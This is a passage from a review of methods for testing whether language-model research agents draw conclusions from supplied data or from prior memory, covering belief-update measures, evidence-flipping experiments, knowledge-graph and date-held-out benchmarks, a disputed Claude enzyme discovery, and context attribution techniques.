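A rational agent has a slope β₁ of zero. If the slope is positive, options the agent already favours tend to gain more support, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. If it is negative, favoured options tend to lose support at the next update, as they would if earlier results had pushed them too high.

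Akke and colleagues' other measure comes from economics. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, showed that a rational agent's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as its uncertainty falls. For beliefs π over several options, the quantities are

movement = Σ (new π − old π)²

uncertainty = 1 − Σ π²

In the example, with ligand B as the only alternative, a good result produces a movement of 0.08 and a bad one 0.18, so the expected movement is 0.12. Uncertainty starts at 0.48 and falls to 0.32 after a good result or 0.42 after a bad one, so the expected reduction is also 0.12. By contrast, an agent that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5 has moved by 0.64 but is no more certain than before. One such swing can be due to chance, but if it happens regularly, the agent is overreacting.

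### Errors that look like overreaction

Both measures have a bias that earlier work had not corrected. If GPT-5-mini reads a belief as too high in one round by accident, the next reading will probably be lower, and the first model will seem to have changed its mind. Akke and colleagues fix the slope by using the reading from the round before, whose error is unrelated to the later ones:

corrected slope = Cov(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

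They checked this on a simulated, perfectly rational agent. With noisy readings, the original formula gave a slope of −0.035, and the corrected one gave 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

After correction, the models still overreacted in every round when results were pooled across all three prompts. The first update, when the models had only their priors, moved their beliefs about three times as much as later updates did. Akke and colleagues conclude that the first results overwrite most of the prior.

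Overconfidence could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose a model regularly gives X-Phos a probability of 0.8 when X-Phos's record justifies only 0.3. The data will then lower that belief more often than they raise it, and the slope will be negative even if the model weighs each result correctly. Akke and colleagues found that the extracted beliefs were overconfident, but could not tell whether the overconfidence came from the models or from GPT-5-mini. The blind prompt partly answers this objection, because under it the models had no chemistry to be overconfident about.

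He and colleagues had found entrenchment using the same basic slope when models forecast events, discussed contested opinions and predicted whether a conference would accept a paper. The uncorrected bias cannot explain their positive slope, because it pushes the slope down. The results more likely differ because He and colleagues compared a model's belief at the start and end of its own reasoning, or of a debate between two copies of the model, whereas in the biochemical campaigns new measurements arrived between rounds.

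### Removing the history

The models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but they mostly proposed candidates that resembled ones already listed in the prompt. Akke and colleagues call this context-stickiness. To test whether the list was responsible, they removed the results from the prompt and gave the models a statistical tool that learned from every result. The models could still query the tool for promising candidates and make the final choice.

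Without the history, the models chose uncertain candidates about as often as Thompson sampling, a standard statistical method that explores by making a random but plausible guess about the data and testing whatever looks best under that guess. The researchers had also disabled the tool's filters in these runs, so they tested the two changes separately with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing the history made the proposals more novel, while disabling the filters had almost no effect. The proposals still stayed much closer to earlier candidates than random ones would have, and removing the history closed only about a sixth of that gap.

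It had no detectable effect on average performance. Searching close to the best result so far helps on some problems but not on others. The experiment also does not measure how useful the data were to the model, because the tool still passed on what it had learned from them.

Akke and colleagues use context-stickiness to reinterpret Gupta and colleagues' finding that permuted feedback made little difference. Permuting the labels leaves the same genes in the prompt, so a model that searches near the listed genes will behave much the same. This explanation also complicates Akke and colleagues' own result. If a model's beliefs shift toward whatever it has just tested, regardless of the outcome, the belief measures will record the shift as a reaction to data. Running these measures on campaigns with permuted results would show how much of the shift depends on the outcomes.

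### Changing the data so that the answer changes

Zhang and Li studied agents that answer questions by writing code to analyse a data file. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built from published studies that measured gene activity in individual cells. They ran Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, two versions of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex, and Sonnet 5 in a biomedical agent called Biomni.

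One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li made three edited versions of the file:

- The null version changed the order of the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which should not affect the answer.
- The withdrawn version deleted PECAM1.
- The flipped version swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that the data now pointed to PAX7.

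For each question, they chose a statistic in advance and used it to confirm that every edit worked. They also removed clues from the files' metadata, because during development one agent had discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file.

Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) gives credit for a correct answer only if the same agent also responds properly to both kinds of altered evidence:

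EGA = P( a(E) = c, and a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent flags W, and a(F) = c′ )

Here a is the agent's answer, and E, W and F are the original, withdrawn and flipped data. The original answer is c, and c′ is the answer the flipped data support. To flag W, the agent must state that the data do not support an answer.

With the original data, all 16 runs on the tendon question chose PECAM1, so accuracy was 100%. All 16 still chose it when the gene was missing, although three flagged the problem. When the evidence was reversed, five runs switched to PAX7, including those three, so EGA was 3/16, or 19%.

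Across the 18 questions, the Claude agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it. Their EGA was 41%. They followed the flipped evidence in 61% of runs. In just 35% of withdrawn runs, they stated that the data could not settle the question, and in most of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. The null edits changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

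Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate model with the original data (87%) but had the highest EGA (56%). Some of that lead came from runs in which it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't recognise that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of EGA that requires the agent to flag the missing evidence, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

### When keeping the old answer is reasonable

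An EGA of 41% does not mean that the agents recalled the other answers from memory, since they could have reached some of them by elimination. With a closed list of options, an agent can check three genes, find that none fits and choose the fourth. That is a legitimate use of the data, but it fails the withdrawal test unless the agent also flags the missing gene. When Zhang and Li added an option stating that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of withdrawn runs and never with intact data. Their credit for the original answer on withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%.

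The flip has a different weakness. The tendon question asks which gene "was used" in a published study, and editing the file does not change which gene the researchers used. Even when a question concerns the data alone, an agent may be justified in rejecting a file that contradicts textbook biology. In one flipped file, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells appeared mainly in its cone cells. Sonnet 5 treated the gene as probably mislabelled and kept the answer that fits textbook biology.

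Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%). But in many cases the evidence affected the agent's report even though it didn't change the answer. After a flip, only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer reported that the data fully supported it, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the flip.

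### What masking takes away

On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a code, using the same code in the data, the question, the options and the background text. These are the percentages with real and masked names:

| Model | Correct without data, real | Correct without data, masked | Followed flip, real | Followed flip, masked | EGA, real | EGA, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
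| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 37 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 37 | 43 | 97 | 23 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73 | 3 | 70 | 83 | 57 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 30 | 53 | 93 | 20 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87 | 27 | 53 | 87 | 23 | 53 |

When the gene names were hidden, the share of reversals in the data that the Claude agents followed, taken together, rose from 58% to 93%. Their accuracy on the original data barely changed (94% with names and 91% without), so they could analyze the data in both conditions. Together, these results are strong evidence that knowledge of the genes had kept the agents from following the reversed data.

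Following more flips with the names hidden is weaker evidence that the models had been wrong to use that knowledge, because a careful biologist would do the same. Without names, nobody could notice that a blood-vessel gene had appeared in the wrong cells. Masking therefore removes the grounds for suspecting a faulty file as well as the temptation to recall an answer.

The blind prompt in the chemistry campaigns removes even more. A chemist knows that potassium acetate and caesium acetate share an ingredient, so a result for one is informative about the other. When the prompt replaces both names with plant names, the model has to learn this connection from its few experiments. The alias prompt is a better test of recall because it keeps the chemical properties, provided that they do not reveal the names.

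Masking can also leave models able to use some of their prior knowledge. On one of the ten questions, models without data still answered correctly 80% of the time because they recognised the study from its background description and remembered its findings.

### Reading traces and changing inputs

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) checked agents' written traces for ignored evidence. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, such as identifying ions in a solution and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. They report that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces.

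That figure comes from a sample of the runs (626 traces, according to the appendix). Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each trace into a graph. It labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments, and linked two steps wherever the text showed that one informed the other. A trace counts as ignoring evidence if it contains a result with no link to any later step.

A trace appears to count if it contains even one unused result, so longer traces are more likely to count. If an agent ignored 5% of its results, a trace with 5 results would have a 23% chance of containing an unused one, and a trace with 20 would have a 64% chance. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, had the highest rate (81%), compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. The appendix's text gives 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, which contradicts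 its table.

The labelling rules probably raised the rate too. Every response from a tool counted as evidence, apparently including routine confirmations that a file had been copied. That would help explain why the rate was higher in tasks that follow a set procedure (82%) than in those that require testing hypotheses (60%). The labelling model was also told to leave out any link it was unsure of, and it read the trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could miss cases where the agent used a result much later. Experts agreed with 95.7% of its labels in a check of 25 traces, but checking existing labels is a weak test for missing links.

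Any method that reads traces has a more basic limit. Zhang and Li prove that a single run cannot establish whether an answer depends on the data. They imagine two agents that write the same analysis and answer for the original file, but only one of them would change its answer if the file changed. A judge who reads only the original run has to give both the same verdict, but could tell them apart by editing the file and running both agents again.

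Conversely, an intervention can show that the answer depends on the evidence without showing how the agent reached it. In the withdrawn runs, only the agents' own explanations showed that some had used elimination.

Ríos-García and colleagues also intervened by starting agents partway through an earlier run. On the ion and spectroscopy tasks, starting with nearly all of a failed run reduced the success rate to 12% or less. The agents clearly depended on what was already in the prompt. But the inserted material included both earlier reasoning and tool results, so the experiment cannot show which lowered the success rate.

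### Why some studies find overreaction and others neglect

These measures can conflict for the same agent, because a model can overreact to some results and neglect others. For example, a model might receive five results, change its mind completely because of the best one and never mention the other four. Its beliefs would have moved too much, and its trace would contain unused evidence.

The strength of the prior explains more of the difference between Akke and colleagues' results and Zhang and Li's. In the chemistry campaigns, the models knew general principles but apparently not the best candidates, while the Claude agents could answer 83% of the cell questions without opening a file. Masking the genes weakened that prior and made the agents follow the data. Zhang and Li also tried four synthetic genetics problems for which the models had little relevant knowledge. When the data in these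 problems were flipped, the Claude agents' answers changed correctly 53% of the time, about as often as two runs on the same data agreed (47%).

GPT-5.4's preference for X-Phos also fits this explanation. Beliefs moved too much on average, but its strong preference for this famous ligand persisted through ten rounds of results. However, knowing the answer to a particular question did not make the Claude agents more resistant to reversed evidence, which counts against the explanation. They followed 62% of flips when they had answered the question correctly without data and 57% when they had not.

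The type of task may matter too. An agent planning experiments can try a surprising option and correct itself in the next round. The agents in the cell study had one chance to choose from a short list, which favours the answer their prior knowledge suggests.

Research on people suggests another possibility. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. For example, someone who moves from 50% to 70% after any piece of evidence will overreact when it justifies only 55% and underreact when it justifies 95%. A handful of experiments out of 1,728 possible combinations is weak evidence about which combination is best, whereas a file covering thousands of cells can be strong evidence about which gene marks a cell type. If language models react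 to evidence as people do, both findings could be right. Zhang and Li could test this by keeping the flip in their files, reducing the number of cells, and seeing whether the agents' answers changed.

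## Hidden links and later discoveries

Zhang and Li could mark their agents' answers because they had edited the data files and knew which answer each file supported. A new hypothesis has no known answer to check it against, so researchers hide a known finding and check whether a model can arrive at it. Some delete the finding from a knowledge graph and show the model the rest. Others choose findings published after the model's training data ended.

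Deleting a link hides it from the prompt, but the model's weights may still store the same fact from the original papers. Date-held-out tests use later findings, which are supposed to be absent from the model's memory as well.

### Deleting a link

In *Improving Scientific Hypothesis Generation with Knowledge Grounded Large Language Models*, Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2024) used deleted links to test a system called KG-CoI ("knowledge grounded chain of ideas"). They started from PubTator3, a graph of relations between genes, chemicals and diseases drawn from published biomedical papers. For each question, they removed the link between two items and asked a model whether one stimulates the other, inhibits it or has no relation to it. The test has 300 questions, 100 for each answer, so random guessing would score 33%.

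KG-CoI first looks for chains of relations that connect the two items indirectly. A model turns the question and the chains into search keywords, and a search program uses them to find abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The model then reads the chains and the abstracts, reasons step by step and chooses an answer. Xiong and colleagues compared this with three simpler methods, and these are the percentages of correct answers:

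| Model | Names only, direct answer | Names only, step by step | With abstracts | KG-CoI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | 56.7 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.0 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.3 | 74.3 | 75.7 | 86.0 |

The stated aim was to have models propose relations "without prior knowledge of the facts", but the first column makes that hard to believe. The three larger models got at least 70% right from nothing but two names. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

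k + (1 − k)/3

For GPT-4o's 73.3%, k is 0.6. Some of that 60% may be sensible inference from what the model knows about each item separately. But the way Xiong and colleagues chose the links makes recall likely. They moved through the graph from item to item, each time picking the "stimulate" or "inhibit" relation reported in the most papers. They also rejected a link if the opposite relation had at least half as many papers.

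These rules give a reliable answer key because they favour well-documented facts with little dispute, but those are also the facts a model is most likely to have learned. Any test that hides published links faces this trade-off, because the evidence that makes researchers confident of an answer is also in the training data.

### What remains after the deletion

The search can also return the answer. The published description of KG-CoI mentions no date limit on the PubMed abstracts and no step that excludes the papers behind a deleted link. When Xiong and colleagues removed the abstracts from KG-CoI, accuracy fell by 9.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 2.7 for GPT-4o. They suggest that more advanced models were trained on more of the literature and so depend less on the abstracts. That is plausible, but it also means that the strongest models had probably been trained on the papers that reported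 the hidden links.

The links that remain in the graph can also reveal the answer. One question is about carbon tetrachloride, a liver poison, and the gene SLC17A5, and the correct answer is "stimulate". All four models got this right with KG-CoI, but none did from memory or from abstracts alone. The remaining graph linked both the poison and the gene to liver failure and to silymarin, a plant extract that researchers test as a protection against liver damage. A single experiment that gave animals carbon tetrachloride and silymarin and then measured SLC17A5 could have produced these links and the deleted one. If so, the experiment's other findings were still in the graph after the deletion.

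The chains from the graph, without abstracts, raised GPT-4o's score to 83.3%, 9 points more than it scored by reasoning step by step from the names. To find out how much of this gain came from inference, researchers would have to remove every relation that comes from a paper reporting the hidden link, and keep those papers out of the search results.

### Findings from after the cutoff

A date-held-out test works only if the finding was new to both the model and its search tool. Let t be the date when a finding first became public in any form, T the date of the latest text in the model's training data, and S the date of the latest document that the search tool can return. The test needs

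T < t and S < t

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Large Language Models are Zero Shot Hypothesis Proposers*. They divided biomedical papers into a "seen" set, with 2,700 pairs of background text and hypothesis from papers published before January 2023, and an "unseen" set, with 200 pairs from August 2023. A model read the background and wrote a hypothesis, and one of the scores measured how many words and phrases the model's hypothesis shared with the paper's.

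If models were recalling hypotheses, they should have done better on the seen papers. Most did about equally well on both, and some did slightly better on the unseen ones. On BLEU, one measure of overlap, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 13.9 out of 100 on seen papers and 15.5 on unseen ones, and Llama-2-70B scored 11.0 and 11.4. Qi and colleagues suggest that generating hypotheses is too complex for the models to make good use of their stored knowledge.

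A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prepared both the background and the hypothesis from the same paper, so a model could match many words by restating the background, whatever the paper's date. PMC-LLaMA-13B, a small medical model, scored about 40 for unseen papers on ROUGE, another measure of overlap, while no other model reached 28. Yet its hypotheses received the second-lowest quality rating among the eight models given no examples. A high overlap score may therefore reflect copying, which would hide any effect of memory. *Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators* (2024), a later version of the study, kept the seen and unseen sets.

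### TruthHypo and its missing year

*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, from the group behind KG-CoI, introduced TruthHypo, a benchmark that combines the date split with a graph. The group again used PubTator3 and divided it by PubMed's ID numbers for papers, which rise over time. The seen part contains relations from papers published before 2023, and the unseen part contains those from papers published from 2024 on. They removed an unseen relation if the seen part already linked the same two items, and kept only relations that at least two of the later papers reported. After they added pairs with no known relation, the test had 2,024 questions, each with three possible answers.

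Every model answered under four conditions: from memory alone, with chains from the seen graph, with PubMed articles from before 2023, and with both. The date limit keeps the search from returning later articles that contain the answer, which was possible in KG-CoI. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Memory alone | With graph | With literature | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
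| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 | 43.7 | 44.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0 | 60.2 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.8 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 62.2 | 60.8 | 67.0 |

Choosing the most common answer for each type of question would score 41%, so Llama-3.1-8B shows almost no ability to predict the findings. The other three models score above 41% from memory alone. If the date split works, they cannot be recalling these findings, so a prior can support predictions about new results as well as recall of old ones.

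All four models did worse on the newer questions than on the deleted links. With step-by-step reasoning and no context in both tests, the difference was 12.5 points for GPT-4o, 13.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, 14.2 for GPT-4o-mini and 21.6 for Llama-3.1-70B. Recall of well-known links is a likely reason, but it may not be the only one. The two tests also cover different relations in different proportions, and the answers to the newer questions rest on fewer papers.

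With about 2,000 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly one point, so most of the small differences in the table could be due to chance. The three clearly larger gains are 8.2 points for Llama-3.1-70B with the graph, 5.9 for the same model with both sources, and 5.1 for GPT-4o with both.

GPT-4o's result is odd because neither the graph nor the literature helped it much alone. Judging from the benchmark's precision and recall, it recognised about 940 of the 1,350 real links from memory and gave the right direction for about 710. With the graph, it recognised about 1,150 but got the direction right for only about 750. A chain of relations can indicate that two items are connected without showing whether one raises or lowers the other. With both sources, it recognised about 1,200 and got the direction right for about 870, so the articles may have supplied directions that the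 graph lacked.

The benchmark provides further evidence that a claim's agreement with a source does not prove that the model used that source. GPT-4o-mini explained each answer, and a checking program compared the claims in those explanations with the seen graph and the older literature. When the model had received neither, the two sources together still supported 74% to 79% of its claims, depending on the type of question.

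The split leaves out papers from 2023, which weakens the conclusion about memory. The seen part stops at the end of 2022, and the unseen part starts in 2024. The researchers write that the unseen relations were unavailable before 2024, but the filter they describe checks only the seen part. A link first reported in mid-2023 and confirmed in two papers in 2024 would pass the filter. The researchers say only that the models' training data came from before 2024, so it could include the 2023 report. Requiring at least two later papers to report a relation probably makes such cases more common, because scientists often repeat a result within a year or two. Removing every pair that a 2023 paper had already linked would fix this.

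### Uncertain dates

It is hard to determine when a model's training data ended, because developers may give a single date or none, and they often train a model in several phases with data from different periods. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates the dates by testing models' knowledge of different periods and finding the points where it changes. It allows for several partial cutoffs in one model and distinguishes refusals to answer from missing knowledge. A partial cutoff makes a date-held-out test ambiguous, because the training data may include some papers from a given month and not others.

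*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) compares how models perform on neuroscience papers published before and after their reported training cutoffs. The test turns each of 30 papers into a tree of research questions, experiments and results. An agent proposes a question and an experiment, receives the paper's actual result, and repeats this until it is ready to draw conclusions. Cui tested five models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their cutoffs. Cui takes this as evidence that some of the models' apparent skill comes from memory.

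The comparison is a fairly weak test of that. With only thirty papers, few fall on each side of a cutoff, and the newer ones may be harder. The dates are also doubtful. Cui lists Claude Sonnet 4.5's cutoff as 1 September 2025, the same month as its release, which leaves very little time for training and testing. If the data ended earlier, some papers that Cui counted as seen were new to the model. Cui also warns that developers may have updated models without announcing it, so the models may have seen some papers counted as unseen. Both errors would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so they are unlikely to explain the drop.

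Publication dates cause a similar problem. Biologists often post a preprint many months before a journal publishes the paper, and may describe the work at conferences even earlier. A journal paper from 2025 can therefore report a finding that was already in a model's training data in 2024. The test depends on t, the date the finding first became public, which researchers would have to look up for every paper.

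Testing many papers from before and after a model's cutoff reduces the dependence on exact dates. *Test of Time* (2025) produced 1,643 questions from 20,277 mathematics and physics papers spanning 26 months, including at least six months on either side of the cutoff of each of its eight models. A drop in each model's accuracy near its own cutoff would suggest recall, while a gradual decline at the same time for all models would suggest that the questions had become harder.

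Researchers can also ask a model whether it knows a paper. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a system that proposes research ideas. It limited the system's search tool to papers from before January 2026 and used later papers as targets. It also asked five models about ten of the later papers each, and no model recognised any. *IdeaScientist* acknowledges that this can't rule out contamination, because a model may have absorbed a method without being able to name the paper it came from. Ten papers per model is also a small sample, since a model that could recognise one paper in five would still fail on all ten about 11% of the time.

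Limiting the search tool by date is harder on the open web than in a database like PubMed. A page that first appeared in 2024 may contain an update from 2026, and a newer article can mention a result in passing. Saving a fixed collection of documents before the finding became public would avoid this problem.

A developer could better rule out memory by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. Any later finding could then serve as a test. But the model would have less text to learn from and would probably be weaker than commercial models, so its results would not show how those models behave. The developer would also need reliable dates for billions of documents.

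### Later findings that were easy to guess

A test can overstate a model's ability to predict discoveries even if every finding in it postdates the model's training data, because some findings are easy to guess. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that models could match most newly approved drugs to their uses, partly because the drugs' names indicated those uses.

*AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of CRISPR screens and asked them to list the 100 genes most likely to be hits. The models received no results, so the task measures only their priors. On the main test set, which uses screens published after 2021, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.157 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.147, on a scale where 0 is a random list and 1 is a perfect one. A simple method that listed the genes that were most often hits in earlier screens of the same broad type scored 0.133. The share of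 listed genes that were hits was 0.22 for both this method and Gemini, and 0.20 for GPT-5.4.

Most of Gemini's score may therefore reflect knowing which genes are usually important. A fairer measure of foresight would subtract what a simple forecast achieves:

foresight = score of the model − score of the simple forecast

Gemini's lead on this measure is 0.024 rather than 0.157. Yang and Shi's score for surprising claims uses the same approach, but subtracts the expectations of a panel of models.

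De Brouwer and colleagues also looked for signs of recall. They collected 19 screens from papers that appeared between September 2025 and April 2026. On these, the language models' scores fell by more than those of a small neural network trained only on older screens. This is consistent with the language models' training data having included reports of some of the earlier results. But the neural network scored only 0.057 on the main test set, so its score had less room to fall. Also, 17 of the 19 new screens measure a molecular signal in the cell, a type of screen that is generally harder to predict and makes up only about 12% of the main test set.

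Gemini did better on older screens than on newer ones, but the difference mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for how often other papers had cited each screen. This suggests that repetition matters more than age, since a much-cited screen appears in more of the training text. But scientists may also cite a screen because its result is clear and fits known biology, which would make it easier to predict without any memory of it. The language models still had the best relative scores on the newest screens, so recall can't account for all of their advantage.

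### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Testing a model on an unpublished discovery seems to avoid the problem of dates altogether. Google reported such a test in February 2025, when it presented its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and refine biomedical hypotheses. Biologists at Imperial College London asked the system why a family of mobile DNA elements called cf-PICIs occurs in many species of bacteria. These elements travel in particles that combine their own protein shells with tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. The biologists had found, but not yet published, that the elements can use tails from many different phages and so spread between species. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first among its hypotheses.

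But much of the answer was already public. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the material supplied to the co-scientist included a 2023 paper by the same biologists, which described how the elements take tails from phages. At the time, the biologists thought that an element could take a tail only from a phage in the same cell. The co-scientist had to drop that assumption, which it could have done either by reasoning about it or by failing to take it into account.

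Keeping the result secret therefore hid the conclusion but not the main idea behind it, which changes what the test can show. The hypothesis still has some value, since people also make discoveries by combining published facts. Running the system without the 2023 paper in the prompt would show how much it depended on that text, though the underlying model might still remember the paper from training. Changing the paper to say that the elements borrowed shells instead of tails would test whether the system followed the supplied text.

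### Claude and the repeated DNA

A more recent dispute concerns unpublished work that a model may have received. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced that Claude agents had made a discovery in DNA databases "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system's function is still unknown. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), about 950 agents analysed more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours.

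The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. In the accompanying paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a family of them in very large phages. Each enzyme's gene is next to a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system.

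Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team already knew about the system. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a Turkish report based on a *New York Times* interview, says that he had studied it for four years. His team had often used Claude in the work and given it important findings, and he suspected that Anthropic's discovery had drawn on those findings. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN's Hunt (2026) quoted him as calling the result "essentially the same finding" as the team's unpublished work. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance than the company suggested.

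Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. The *New York Times* reported this in a story that The Irish Times also published, as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If the reply is accurate, it rules out the most direct ways the Copenhagen findings could have reached the agents, but it does not answer the point about guidance. Yoon and colleagues write that they themselves chose reverse transcriptases as the test case, so the agents did not have to decide which of the many enzyme families to examine. Biologists also already knew that these enzymes often occur with partner genes and RNA. How much this choice contributed depends on what else the instructions contained.

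The paper offers evidence that the agents used the DNA. In session transcripts, Claude examines the sequences directly and recognises the unusual repeats. The researchers, all of whom work at Anthropic, also link this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. These findings support the claim that Claude could find the repeats without having heard of them. But as Zhang and Li proved for data analysis, a record of one run can't establish that the answer depended on the data.

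The match between the two findings is weak evidence of copying. If the system is real and its DNA is in public databases, two groups that search carefully could both find it.

Anthropic could test the role of memory by rerunning the search on edited data, with the repeats beside the new enzymes scrambled and similar repeats inserted beside an unrelated reverse transcriptase. Agents that rely on the sequences should report the inserted repeats and not the scrambled ones. If some agents still single out the original family, they would be relying on something other than the repeats, such as memory, the instructions or another feature of the DNA. Publishing the full instructions would help show how much people had directed the search.

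## Tracing a single hypothesis to its sources

The dispute over the Claude agents is about one discovery, but most of the controls described so far compare averages over many outputs. If a real graph adds three facts on average, a reader cannot tell from that average which facts in a particular hypothesis came from the graph.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the parts of a context that support a statement from the parts that cause a model to write it. A model that misreads a sentence may write a statement that nothing in the context supports, even though the misread sentence caused it. When a model recalls a fact that also appears in the context, the context supports the statement but may not have caused it. Comparing probabilities and removing parts of the context test for cause, while checking each claim against the context tests only for support.

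### A hypothesis with three claims

Suppose the solar-cell graph mentions P7, an invented polymer that the model has never encountered, and the model writes this hypothesis: moisture degrades the perovskite film; P7 binds to the lead atoms exposed at the film's surface; a P7 coating will therefore slow the loss of power in humid air. Three of the facts in the graph are:

- F1: (perovskite film, degrades through, moisture uptake)
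- F2: (P7, binds to, exposed lead atoms)
- F3: (exposed lead atoms, attach to, P7)

F2 and F3 state the same fact in opposite directions, which can happen when a program builds a graph from several papers. The experimenter keeps the wording of the hypothesis fixed and computes the probability the model assigns to it with and without parts of the graph. The table gives invented figures for how far the natural logarithm of each claim's probability falls when those parts are removed.

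| Claim | No graph | Without F1 | Without F2 | Without F3 | Without F2 and F3 | Does the graph entail it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moisture degrades the film | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Yes |
| 2. P7 binds to the lead atoms | 12.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 11.5 | Yes |
| 3. A P7 coating will slow the loss of power | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |

### The same text with and without the graph

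The figures in the "no graph" column come from the difference

log P(y | q, c) − log P(y | q)

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the change in log probability from adding the graph is the sum of the changes for each claim. The total here is 13.5, so the model is about 730,000 times as likely to write this exact text with the graph as without it. Claim 2 accounts for almost all of the 13.5.

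The comparison goes back to Du and colleagues, whose persuasion score averages this difference over everything the model might write with the context. They checked the score against the answers of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on 122 question topics. Contexts whose answers the model adopted scored significantly higher than the others for 59% of topics with open questions, but only 34% with yes-or-no questions. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) extends the score to account for similarity between possible answers. One version, which ignores similarity, measures the change in the probability of a single chosen answer, which is close to what tracing a single hypothesis requires.

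A small difference is ambiguous. The 0.5 for claim 1 means that the model would have been almost as likely to write the claim without the graph, but it may still have used F1. A large difference can also be misleading because it depends on the wording. If the graph contains the phrase "moisture uptake", a hypothesis with that phrase becomes more probable even if the idea came from memory.

Later claims in a hypothesis can look independent of the graph when they depend on it through earlier ones. Claim 3's probability barely falls when the experimenter removes the graph, because claims 1 and 2 stay in the text and claim 2 already states what P7 does. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also score each statement given the preceding part of the response. If the experimenter instead scored claim 3 directly after the question, the fall might be 10 rather than 1.

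### Removing one fact at a time

To find out which facts matter, an experimenter can remove each one separately, a method called leave-one-out. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) applies it to whole documents. For a text y of |y| tokens and a context C, the score of document d is

a(d) = (1/|y|) · [ log P(y | q, C) − log P(y | q, C without d) ]

The method sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. This makes documents easier to compare but hides how little the context may have mattered overall. If the method scored claim 1 alone, using the three facts as documents, F1 would get a score of one, although removing it causes a drop of only 0.4.

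Leave-one-out fails on claim 2 because F2 and F3 are largely redundant. Removing F2 alone causes a drop of 0.3 and removing F3 alone causes a drop of 0.2, so neither seems important, but removing both causes a drop of 11.5. Such redundancy may also have contributed to the battery results, where half a graph gave much of the benefit of a whole one.

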